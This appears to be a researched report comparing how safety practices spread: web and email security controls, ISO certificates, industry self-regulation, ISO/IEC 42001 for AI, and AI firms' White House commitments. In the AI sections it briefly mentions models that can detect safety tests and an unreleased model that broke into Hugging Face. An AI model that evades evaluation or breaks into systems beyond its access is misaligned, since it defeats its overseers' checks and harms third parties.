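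The pressure to copy Anthropic's safety practices is also likely to be weakest on companies that seldom compete with it for staff or customers. Anthropic doesn't sell to companies based in China, so Chinese developers can't lose those customers to it, however much the customers value safety.

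## What made some cybersecurity controls spread and others stall

Website owners, email senders and network operators also take precautions that mostly protect other people. Anyone can measure the adoption of several of these precautions by scanning the internet, so researchers know far more about how they spread than about how AI safety practices do. Some reached most of the internet within a few years, but one has barely spread in two decades.

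| Control | What it does | Who does the work | Early uptake | Recent uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts traffic between a browser and a website | Website owner | 30–45% of page loads (2015) | 95–99% (since about 2020) |
| DMARC | Tells mail services what to do with messages that forge a domain's address | Domain owner | 4.6% of popular domains (2017) | 46% (July 2026) |
| RPKI | Records which network may announce a block of internet addresses | Address holder signs, other networks check | 12% of routes (January 2019) | 60% (February 2026) |
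| DNSSEC | Signs the records that turn website names into numeric addresses | Domain owner signs, internet provider checks | Introduced about 20 years ago | 7% of domains signed (2025) |

The HTTPS figures are for Google's Chrome browser and come from *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025). The DMARC figures come from an early scan of a million popular domains, reported in *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), and a similar scan that now runs daily, described in Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*. The RPKI figures come from *Identifying Current Barriers in RPKI Adoption* (Testart, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) and *Routing security in APAC* (2026), published by APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. APNIC also published the DNSSEC figure, in *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation*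 (2026). The rows measure different things, so the trend within each row matters more than comparisons between rows.

For every control in the table, those who deploy it get only part of the benefit. HTTPS mostly protects a site's visitors, and DMARC protects people who would otherwise receive forged mail. RPKI and DNSSEC stop internet users from being directed to an impostor's machine.

### How encryption became normal on the web

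To offer HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a digital document that verifies its identity. Certificates used to be fairly expensive and tedious to get, according to *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*. In late 2015, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began offering free certificates that servers could request and renew automatically. It had issued a million certificates by March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018 (figures quoted in Willison, 2025).

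Encryption was already spreading when Let's Encrypt began. Aas (2025), who runs the service, reports in *A Note from our Executive Director* that 39% of page loads were encrypted at the start and over 95% are now in many parts of the world, but does not claim all the credit. By November 2016, desktop users of Chrome were loading more than half of their pages over HTTPS (Google, 2016). Chrome did not label all unencrypted pages "Not secure" until 2018, so that label can't explain the earlier rise, though it may have contributed to the rest.

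The label was also a weak warning. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people may not notice it and that it appears only after the browser has exposed their data. But a stronger warning would have interrupted people constantly while much of the web was unencrypted.

By 2025 HTTPS use had hardly grown for five years, but so few unencrypted sites were left that Google could be stricter. Thompson and colleagues tested a version of Chrome that asks users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. The typical user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google made the permission request the default for everyone in October 2026.

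Many of the remaining sites could have switched to HTTPS without great difficulty. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic and found that for many of them the change "simply has not received attention". A warning that customers see is harder to ignore than a recommendation. Some sites do have a technical reason for not switching. A home router's settings page, for instance, uses an address that many other routers share, so nobody can easily certify who owns it. Chrome's default warning excludes such private pages.

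Chrome has so many users that Google can also set deadlines for the rest of the web. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026), Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates that depend on a certain type of cryptographic key. From 15 March 2027, visitors to affected sites will see a full-page warning, so site owners have just over three months from the announcement to replace their certificates.

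### The conditions for bulk email

Anyone can put a false sender address on an email. Two older measures help mail services detect this. SPF lists the servers that may send a domain's mail, and DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC builds on both. The domain's owner publishes a short record asking mail services to handle messages that fail the checks in one of three ways: deliver them anyway ("none"), mark them as spam ("quarantine") or refuse them ("reject"). The owner can also use the record to request reports on failed messages.

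In 2022 Gmail started requiring senders to use some form of authentication. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75%. In October 2023 Google announced stricter rules for anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, and Yahoo introduced similar ones. From 2024 these bulk senders had to use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. Microsoft followed in May 2025.

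Google phased in the penalties, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Senders first received error codes identifying what they had done wrong, and then temporary and permanent rejections increased from November 2025. A domain that reaches the limit even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender, so it can't escape the rules by sending less mail later.

The conditions had a large effect. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures showing that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a reduction of 265 billion. Valimail sells email authentication, so it has an interest in reporting good results, but Berezin's independent scans also show a jump in the number of DMARC records.

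However, the conditions accept a DMARC policy of "none", and many senders have gone no further. Of the million domains in Berezin's July 2026 scan, 458,467 had a DMARC record, but only about 215,000 (46.9% of those with a record) had a policy of quarantining or rejecting every message that failed. The most common record, which 58,064 domains publish, contains only the version number and "none". It includes no request for the reports its owner would need before moving safely to a stricter policy.

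A policy of "none" can be a sensible first stage, because a strict policy may block a company's own mail if SPF or DKIM is set up badly. But few domains leave that stage quickly. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) checked 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, 19,625 domains collected reports but gave recipients no protection. By December, only about 11% of these had moved to a policy that dealt with all forged mail. Nearly 90% of the whole sample never changed their settings.

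Berezin concludes that DMARC spread as a formality, which is mostly right about the publishing of DMARC records. But Google's requirements also made bulk senders authenticate their own mail, which was a real change. In both cases, senders did little more than Google required.

### Why DNSSEC stalled

When someone looks up a website's address, an attacker can forge the reply. DNSSEC prevents this only if the domain's owner has signed its records and the visitor's internet provider checks the signature. By 2025, checking had reached 36%, but only 7% of domains were properly signed. CircleID points out that different people control signing and checking. One provider can start checking for all its customers at once, as KPN did for 30 to 40% of Dutch internet users, whereas signing usually has to happen domain by domain.

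Most organisations that run top-level domains, such as .com and .net, signed them long ago. APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) found signatures on 92% of top-level domains, but on only 4.3% of the names registered under .com.

Signing a domain can involve several manual steps with more than one company, and the owner has to repeat some of them whenever the keys change. A mistake can make the domain unreachable for everyone whose provider checks signatures. When signing works, the owner sees no difference, and browsers don't warn visitors about unsigned domains. APNIC's account compares the process to the way certificates worked before Let's Encrypt. Automatic signing already works in several countries' domains, including Switzerland's .ch and Sweden's .se. But .com, which has 42% of all domain names, can't use it without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain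 name system.

A few countries achieved much higher DNSSEC adoption by offering discounts for it. *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*, by the Dutch registry SIDN, reports that more than half of the names in the Dutch, Swedish, Czech and Norwegian domains are signed. In all four, the registry that runs the domain charged registrars, the companies that sell names to the public, less for signed names. SIDN later offered similar small rebates for other standards. Wullink (2019), in *Incentivizing the adoption of (new) standards*, reports that the one for DMARC was only 16 cents a year, off a wholesale price of €3.40.

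A registrar with 100,000 names would save €16,000 a year by signing them, and it could sign them all with the same software. The owner of a single website would save only 16 cents, which is too little to persuade anyone to act. Norway's registry made signing easier for registrars by letting them sign names without asking each owner, and it paid for their training. Registrars signed a large share of Norwegian names within a few months, and in 2018 ten registrars accounted for 98.4% of all signed names.

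*Measuring the quality of DNSSEC deployment* notes that the Dutch and Swedish registries also check every day that the signatures work. A registrar therefore can't collect the rebate for a meaningless record, whereas a bulk sender can meet Google's requirement with a DMARC policy of "none".

These registries also helped to develop DNSSEC and wrote software for it, so the rebates don't account for all of the adoption. Still, one Dutch registrar, TransIP, switched on DNSSEC to get the rebate on .nl names, and signing also rose in .com and .eu, where it earned no rebate. The rebates' effect had limits. SIDN's *DNSSEC Inventory, February 2017* (2017) reports that 46% of Dutch names were signed and that every registrar with a very large portfolio had joined. SIDN's *Majority of Dutch domains and internet users have DNSSEC security* shows that by late 2022 the share of signed names was growing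 by only one or two points a year.

### How far gatekeepers explain the pattern

The histories of HTTPS and DMARC suggest that a control spreads when adopting it takes little money or effort and a gatekeeper makes it the default or a condition of access. A gatekeeper is a firm or body that others must go through to reach users.

Multi-factor login, which adds a second proof of identity to a password, was used far more at a service that required it than at one that left it optional. Outsiders can't scan for it, so these figures come from the services themselves. Twitter let users choose, and only 2.3% of active accounts had it switched on in the second half of 2020. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, began requiring it of contributors in 2023, and about 95% of those who received the requirement that year complied. Programmers probably find it easier than most people do, but that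 is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

RPKI fits less neatly. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and for decades they accepted these announcements without checking them. With RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses signs a record of which network may announce it, and other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the record. Engineers standardised the system in 2012, but it took off only around 2019 and 2020, when several of the largest carriers began to reject these announcements. Doug Madory, who studies internet traffic at the monitoring company Kentik, told APNIC's podcast that RPKI "became real" at that point. Until then, neither signing nor checking was of much use, because few networks did either.

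The carriers made signing worthwhile but never required it for access, and they still accept unsigned routes. By July 2026, the share of signed routes had reached about 66% for IPv4, the older and more widely used kind of address, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past*.

Checking has spread more slowly than signing. An address holder can sign with little more than a click, but a network that rejects routes may cut off legitimate traffic by mistake. APNIC found networks rejecting false routes at only 26.6% of its test points. Even so, a few large carriers can protect many others. In September 2024 a Brazilian provider that was blocking X, formerly Twitter, accidentally announced to its neighbours that it was the way to reach X. X had already signed its most important routes. The false route did not spread, and X kept working outside Brazil.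 Madory counts this as a success for RPKI, although he can't be certain what stopped the route.

DMARC and RPKI thus both stalled after the first step. Publishing a record is safe, but most organizations that stop there do so because the next step could block legitimate email or network traffic. With DNSSEC, even the first step can take a website offline.

A gatekeeper also doesn't need to threaten anyone. The Dutch registry offered a rebate, and HTTPS passed the halfway mark before Chrome introduced broad warnings. But in each successful case, a few large organisations made the change easy or worthwhile for many small ones. A handful of cases with known outcomes can't establish a general law, but they are evidence against relying on millions of separate owners to act on good advice.

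### Patching never ends

A website with a certificate that renews automatically can stay encrypted for years without anyone's attention, but patching, or installing fixes for newly discovered software flaws, has to be done repeatedly. If a firm has a 95% chance of fixing each serious flaw before an attacker uses it, and 20 such flaws appear in a year, it has only a 36% chance of fixing them all in time, assuming the chances are independent.

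The response to Heartbleed shows how unevenly firms patch. This flaw in widely used encryption software, made public in April 2014, let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. A team led by the computer scientist Zakir Durumeric scanned the web repeatedly afterwards. The most popular sites fixed the flaw within about two days. Among the top million, patching had largely stopped after two weeks, and about 3% of the sites that used HTTPS were still vulnerable nearly two months after the announcement.

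Although the fix was free and the flaw was in the news, some operators apparently delayed patching because they had not realised that they were affected. When the researchers wrote to the operators of vulnerable servers, those they contacted first were nearly 50% more likely to patch than those they had not yet contacted.

Automatic updates make patching more like HTTPS, and phones and browsers now install most fixes by themselves. Companies often hesitate to allow this on their main systems because a faulty update can interrupt the business, so they need staff who know what software the company runs, can test a fix and can work at short notice.

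### The security poverty line

Some firms lack the staff to adopt security controls. Wendy Nather, a security analyst, coined the term "security poverty line" for the level of money and staff below which a firm cannot protect itself. A firm below the line may want to act but have only one technician, who is busy keeping the computers running.

Testart and colleagues found signs that smaller networks had more trouble fitting RPKI into their regular work, and that universities, government bodies and other organisations outside the internet business knew less about it and had less reason to adopt it. Similar difficulties can keep a DMARC policy at "none". In a comment on Berezin's article, a man who runs mail servers for his family wrote that he had no time to process the reports and feared that a stricter policy would make things worse.

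But small organisations do not always lag. APNIC found several small and island economies among the leaders in signing routes, because they have few blocks of addresses to sign. HTTPS use hardly depends on wealth, because almost anyone can adopt a control that is free and automatic. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that HTTPS accounts for 99.7% of human web requests in Nigeria and 96.9% in Canada.

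Firms can also get above the line by paying another company to do the work. In 2016, 44.6% of the popular domains that receive email ran their own mail servers, according to Berezin. By July 2026, 22.4% did, while Google handled incoming mail for 21.8% and Microsoft for 16.8%. Their customers get the services of large security teams, but a failure or bad decision at either company can now affect a sixth or more of these domains.

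Insurers can push firms to adopt basic security controls by refusing to cover those that lack them, but for a long time they did little of this. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British research group, concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped. After heavy losses to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, insurers began to require multi-factor login and other controls. Companies that wanted cover had a strong reason to comply, but there is little good evidence on how many changed their practices.

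Chrome tests a website's encryption every time someone visits, but an insurer usually relies on what the customer writes on a form and may discover the truth only after an attack. In 2022 Travelers, an American insurer, sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor login, but Travelers alleged that this protected only its firewall and not its servers. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy.

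### Which AI safety practices resemble HTTPS

The AI safety practices most like HTTPS are those that software can carry out and outsiders can test. A filter for requests about biological weapons is a fairly good example. A specialist could offer one as a service, a small developer could switch it on without building its own, and a cloud company could check it by sending trial requests. But a filter can also refuse legitimate questions, just as a strict DMARC policy can block legitimate email, which is why many policies stay at "none". Developers might therefore set the filter so loosely that it stops very little.

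Safety frameworks and model cards are even easier to check, since anyone can see whether a company has published them. A gatekeeper that required only a published framework would probably get many that commit the company to nothing, because a document with vague thresholds takes little more work to write than a one-line DMARC record. The gatekeeper would do better to test whether the practice works, as the Dutch registry does. Testing an AI safety practice is much harder than checking a signature, especially if a model can detect the test.

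Much of the rest resembles patching because the work is ongoing. Developers have to update their filters as users find new ways around a model's restrictions. Each new model needs fresh tests for dangerous abilities, and attackers keep looking for ways to steal its weights. OpenAI can require automatic monitoring of its most capable models during training, but people still have to investigate the alarms and decide whether to stop training. Second-tier developers with small safety teams are the most likely to fall behind on this work, even if they start with the same filters and documents as the leaders.

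Smaller AI developers could pay outside specialists for some safety work, as small firms pay Google to run their email. A specialist could attack a model before release or supply updated filters every week. It could not easily watch how an unreleased model is used on the developer's own computers, and it could delay a launch only if the developer gave it that power.

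## How ISO certificates spread, and how often the practice came with them

A certificate should be better evidence of a company's practices than a safety framework the company publishes itself, because an outside auditor has visited and made some checks. Over a million organisations hold quality management certificates, and researchers have spent more than thirty years studying why organisations wanted them and whether certification changed how people worked.

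The standards behind these certificates come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a non-profit body in Geneva whose members are national standards institutes.

### What a certificate proves

Most ISO standards are technical, and a laboratory can test whether a plug or a shipping container meets them. A management standard such as ISO 9000, which deals with quality, covers the process behind the product. Castka and Corbett (2013) explain the reasoning in *Management Systems Standards*, a review of more than 200 empirical studies. A firm that works out good procedures, writes them down and actually follows them should usually get good results, and should know what to do when it doesn't.

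The same ISO standard has to suit a steel mill and a sandwich shop, so it can't specify what the product should be like. Each firm decides what counts as a good result. A firm can pass with a mediocre product if its production is consistent and well documented.

To get a certificate, a firm first writes a manual covering areas such as purchasing, design, production and inspection, often with a consultant's help. It then hires a certification body, whose auditors read the documents and check on site that staff follow them. The certificate usually lasts three years, with further audits in between. *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices* (Guler, Guillén and Macpherson, 2002) reports that the process took from nine months to more than two years and cost a firm about $187,000 on average in 1996.

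ISO does not inspect firms itself. Each firm chooses and pays its auditor, and the auditor chooses the body that accredits it. Castka and Corbett point out that no single organisation is responsible for keeping these audits consistent. A strict auditor also risks losing the customer to a more lenient one.

### How customers carried ISO 9000 abroad

In the 1980s, large manufacturers such as Ford and Toyota began inspecting their suppliers' factories instead of checking every delivery. A supplier with many customers had to host inspections and keep separate records for each one. With ISO 9000, a single audit could satisfy all of a supplier's customers.

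The first ISO 9000 certificates date from 1987. Britain had a head start because the new standard drew on a British one, under which about 6,000 certificates had already been issued. The European Community then made ISO 9000 part of its plans for the single market. In a 1991 survey, more than half of the large firms in five European countries required certified supplies.

The standard soon spread well beyond Europe, as these counts from Guler and colleagues show.

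| | September 1993 | December 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 28,096 | 58,963 |
| Germany | 1,534 | 24,055 |
| United States | 2,059 | 24,987 |
| Japan | 434 | 8,613 |
| China | 35 | 8,245 |
| World | 46,571 | 271,847 |

Britain's share of the total fell from 60% to 22% in just over five years.

Guler and colleagues studied what drove the growth in 85 countries from 1993 to 1998. They related the number of certificates in each country to conditions there the year before, controlling for any differences between countries that stayed constant, such as a long tradition of engineering.

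Their most important measure is how many certificates a country's trading partners held. For each partner, they multiplied its certificates by the square of its share of the country's trade, then added up the results. A partner with 20,000 certificates adds 5,000 to the measure (a quarter of 20,000) if it accounts for half of the country's trade, but only 200 if it accounts for a tenth. One major trading partner therefore counts for far more than several minor ones.

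A second measure compares what countries trade instead of whom they trade with. Two countries that both export car parts compete for similar customers, so firms in one may copy certificates they see in the other. The table shows the main estimates as the effect of a 10% increase. For example, the estimate for trading partners is 0.722, which gives an effect of about 7.1% (1.10^0.722 ≈ 1.071).

| What rises by 10% | Effect on a country's certificates |
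|---|---|
| Certificates held by close trading partners | +7.1% |
| Government spending as a share of the economy | +4.5% |
| Foreign investment as a share of the economy | +3.6% |
| Certificates in countries that trade similar goods | +1.4% |
| Technical publications per person | no clear effect |

Guler and colleagues explain the second and third rows by noting that governments and foreign multinationals buy from many suppliers and can insist on a certificate. The last row is more surprising, because countries whose engineers publish a lot about quality and production gained no clear advantage, even though they should find the standard easier to adopt. One possible reason Guler and colleagues give is that firms can get certificates without changing their technical work much.

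These are national totals, so they can't show which customers pressured which suppliers. Trade can spread ideas as well as customers' demands. In an ordinary regression, only the effects of foreign investment and trading partners remained statistically significant.

*Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (Corbett, 2006) used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test a popular account of how the standard spread. In this account, many European firms certified first and required their suppliers, including those abroad, to do the same. The standard then spread to local firms that did not export to Europe. Corbett tested four conditions that would all have to hold if the account were true. The results fit the view that the standard spread partly from customers to their suppliers. Firms may therefore adopt management practices from the countries they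 export to.

Firms without a certificate also had more to lose as others got one. *Diffusion of ISO 9000 standards* (Grajek, 2004) found that certified firms tended to trade with each other more than with uncertified ones. This gave firms a commercial reason to imitate others, beyond following fashion.

The Indian weaving firms' new methods were cheap and profitable, but they hardly spread to neighbouring firms. ISO 9000, by contrast, spread overseas even though it was expensive and its benefits were uncertain. A buyer in Germany can't easily see whether a factory in Mumbai keeps good records of its defects, but can easily ask for a certificate.

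### The environmental standard

ISO 14001 applies the same approach to pollution and other environmental effects. It grew out of worries in the 1990s that freer trade would let firms move polluting factories to countries with lax rules. A firm must write an environmental policy, set targets, monitor its progress and correct problems. It must also commit to obeying the law, but the standard itself sets no emissions limits.

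ISO 14001 has attracted fewer firms than ISO 9000. In 2006, ten years after its launch, 129,199 organisations had adopted it, less than half the number of ISO 9000 certificates eleven years after the first ones. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) puts the totals for 2024 at 676,232 for ISO 14001 and 1,474,118 for ISO 9001, the current form of the quality standard. (Changes from one year to the next mean little. The same survey counted only 837,978 quality certificates in 2023, and a rise of 76% in a year probably reflects who reported.)

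Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett (2007), in *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 and ISO 14000 Certification*, studied 56 countries over nine years and found that the environmental standard, ISO 14001, had a higher rate of diffusion than ISO 9000. A standard can spread quickly among the firms that want it even if fewer firms want it.

They also found that both standards spread between neighbouring countries, but ISO 9000 also spread between trading partners, and ISO 14001 between culturally similar countries. This makes sense if customers care more about the quality of the parts they buy than about pollution from the supplier's factory. Buyers benefit directly from fewer defects, while cleaner water mostly benefits people who live near the factory.

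Without strong customer demand, governments and the public seem to have mattered more at the start. *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2011) tracked 139 countries from 1996 to 2006. Early adoption was more likely where the government was committed to environmental protection, citizens' groups were active and there were not too many law firms per person. These influences later faded, while trade and existing ISO 9000 certificates helped throughout.

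The finding about law firms makes sense because a company that carefully documents its own pollution also creates evidence for anyone who wants to sue it. The United States had only 4% of the world's certified sites in 2006.

### Firms that keep the certificate and skip the work

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained what causes decoupling, the gap between what an organisation adopts and what it does. Organisations need outsiders to regard them as properly run, so they adopt the offices, rules and procedures that outsiders expect. When these get in the way of the actual work, the organisation keeps them for outsiders to see and lets its staff carry on much as before, and nobody has to intend to deceive anyone for this to happen.

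The management scholar Olivier Boiral interviewed people at certified firms and described staff updating their records just before the auditor came. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed certified firms in China and found that they varied considerably in how much they used the ISO standard day to day. Deepa Aravind and Christmann later found that certified sites that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental results than those that implemented it poorly.

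Early research on whether ISO 9000 made a difference was mixed too. Guler and colleagues cite one study in which certification seemed to improve information, training and quality. In other studies they cite, buyers did not think certified firms' products were better, and customers were no more satisfied.

None of this reliably shows how many certificates have no real practice behind them. A firm that has fooled its auditor has little reason to be frank with a researcher, and studies of a few firms can show how decoupling happens but not how common it is. A better test is to measure something the firm can't easily misrepresent.

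### What members of Responsible Care did about pollution

The chemical industry provided such a test. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%, and polls suggested that most people did not distinguish between companies. In 1989 the industry's main trade association in the US responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Nash compared codes of this kind and found them in industries that the public thought dangerous or untrustworthy.

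Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 practices. The codes specified what kinds of activity a company should undertake but not what it should achieve. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, note that a company could comply by redesigning its production or by using less office paper.

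Nobody from outside checked the companies' progress. Each company assessed itself every year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

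They first weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and classed each plant as relatively dirty or clean depending on whether it emitted more or less than that. Finally, they measured how each firm's record changed from year to year.

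Members were typically larger and better known than other firms. They were also dirtier than other firms in their branch of the industry, and they worked in dirtier branches. Economists call this adverse selection. The firms that most need a better reputation have the most reason to join.

Members' relative performance then improved more slowly than that of non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that stricter test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real difference. Their study is good evidence that the programme did not make members clean up faster, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

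The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions, weighted for danger, by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members kept improving at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have focused critics' attention on companies outside it, in which case membership gave companies some protection from criticism.

The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds, although they found no such benefit for toxic pollution. A voluntary code may be enough when the company already has something to lose. An explosion damages its plant and injures its workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the company.

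### Where certification did change conduct

Castka and Corbett give "a heavily qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether these standards improve performance, with better evidence for ISO 9000 than for ISO 14001. David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that those with ISO 9001 certificates were more likely to survive than similar companies without them, and that their sales and employment grew faster. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 large American sources of air pollution and found that sites with ISO 14001 certificates reduced their emissions more than others.

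Better-run firms may be more likely to seek a certificate. Researchers can match similar firms and adjust for their past records, but without an experiment they can't entirely rule this out.

A simple condition helps to explain the different results. Let V be what the certificate is worth to a firm each year, a the chance that an auditor will discover that the firm isn't following its procedures and withdraw the certificate, and c the extra cost of following them, less any savings they bring. A firm that cares only about profit will follow its procedures if

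a·V ≥ c

Suppose a certificate brings in $500,000 of profit a year because important customers insist on it, and following the procedures costs $100,000. The firm will follow them if skipping them carries at least a 20% chance of losing the certificate. If customers hardly care and the certificate is worth only $50,000, following the procedures costs more than it's worth, even if the auditor catches every violation.

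For quality management, c may well be negative because fewer defects save money, so the firm gains from doing the work even if nobody checks. Cutting pollution is more often a net cost, which may be why the evidence is stronger for ISO 9000. In Responsible Care, a was close to zero because members graded themselves and none had ever been expelled.

Customers can raise both a and V. Christmann and Taylor found that Chinese firms followed the standard more closely when their customers wanted them to, monitored them and were likely to punish them if they did not. A customer who asks only to see the certificate raises V but not a, which encourages firms to do the paperwork and little else.

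How auditors are hired and paid also affects what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in which some plants were randomly assigned an auditor, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report emissions as within the limit when they were above it, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Firms seeking ISO certificates still mostly hire and pay their own auditors.

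The American nuclear industry is the best-known example of an industry regulating itself with some success. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox compare the Institute with Responsible Care. They draw on work by Joseph Rees, who concluded that the Institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents.

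| | Who checked | What a failing firm risked | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The firm itself | Expulsion, which never happened | Emissions fell no faster than at non-members |
| ISO 14001 | An auditor the firm hired | Losing its certificate | Emissions fell faster at certified American sites |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Industry inspectors | A report to the government regulator | Lower risk of accidents |

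The last row is backed by enforcement. The Institute twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. But the Institute also had advantages that AI companies lack. Few companies were involved, and they hardly competed with one another because the government regulated the industry closely.

King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to draw on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, often use third parties to check on members, and have a way to change their rules. Responsible Care moved in this direction. Asked about the research, an industry spokesman told Duke's student newspaper that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua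 study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

### An ISO certificate for AI

AI companies can now get a certificate of their own under ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001, and the same arrangement of private auditors, three-year certificates and yearly checks.

Many leading companies hold an ISO certificate for AI management. CEPA, an American think tank, lists Amazon's cloud business AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Large companies can add the standard quite easily because they usually have a similar system for information security. *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act* (2024) describes the extra work as minimal. A certificate that takes a well-organised company so little extra work can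 spread quickly, but it is also weak evidence that the company has changed anything.

It is too early to say much about the wider industry. The 2024 survey of ISO certificates covers sixteen standards, but not this one. *LAAF* (2026), a proposal for making AI applications accountable, calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025.

To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks, consider how its systems could affect people, keep records, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. Beyond that, it has a lot of freedom. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, notes that the standard does not classify the ways an AI system can fail or measure how exposed a particular system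 is. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), what counts as high or unacceptable risk under the standard depends on the company's circumstances, its contracts or the law.

This matters most for the gravest risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control. A company can include them in its assessment, but the standard does not specify which capabilities require action, which tests the company must run or when it must hold a model back. An auditor can check that the company followed its own procedure for judging a risk, even if that procedure is lax. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that a certificate does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

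IBM, for example, has an ISO certificate for its openly released Granite language models but has not published a framework for severe risks. Among certificate holders that have published one, the scores still range from 18% to 34%.

A certificate also covers only what the company chooses to submit. Google's covers its cloud platform, its office software and the Gemini app. A certificate for products on sale does not have to cover an unreleased model staff are testing, like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

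Customers seem to want the certificate, though most of the people saying so have something to sell. CEPA says it reassures nervous corporate customers. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* says buyers increasingly require it of suppliers, and quotes an executive at the data company Snowflake who said AWS's certificate gave Snowflake confidence in AWS as a supplier. But Bright Defense sells help with compliance, and the Snowflake quotation comes from AWS's announcement. No survey yet shows how many buyers refuse to deal with an AI company that lacks the certificate.

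If demand grows, the history of ISO 9000 suggests that the certificate will spread to companies that sell AI to large businesses, including small companies that would not otherwise have considered it. It should have much less effect on developers whose users are private individuals or never sign a contract. As with ISO 14001, buyers will probably not press hard for safeguards that mainly protect other people.

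### What companies did about their White House promises

In July 2023, two years before the first certificates for AI became common, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House at the government's request. Eight more companies followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers try to make their models misbehave, share information about risks, protect model weights and report publicly on what their models can do.

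In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions to see what had happened since. Two researchers independently answered each question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76%, and settled the rest by discussing them with their colleagues.

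The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | All 16 companies |
| Testing that covers every risk the commitments name | 2 companies |
| Share information privately with the government | 2 companies |
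| Rewards and other channels for outsiders who report flaws | 34% on average |
| Protect model weights | 17% on average, with 11 companies at zero |

(Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% for protecting weights. That can't be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none above two-thirds, which would make the average at most 21%. Their other figure, 17%, fits the individual scores.)

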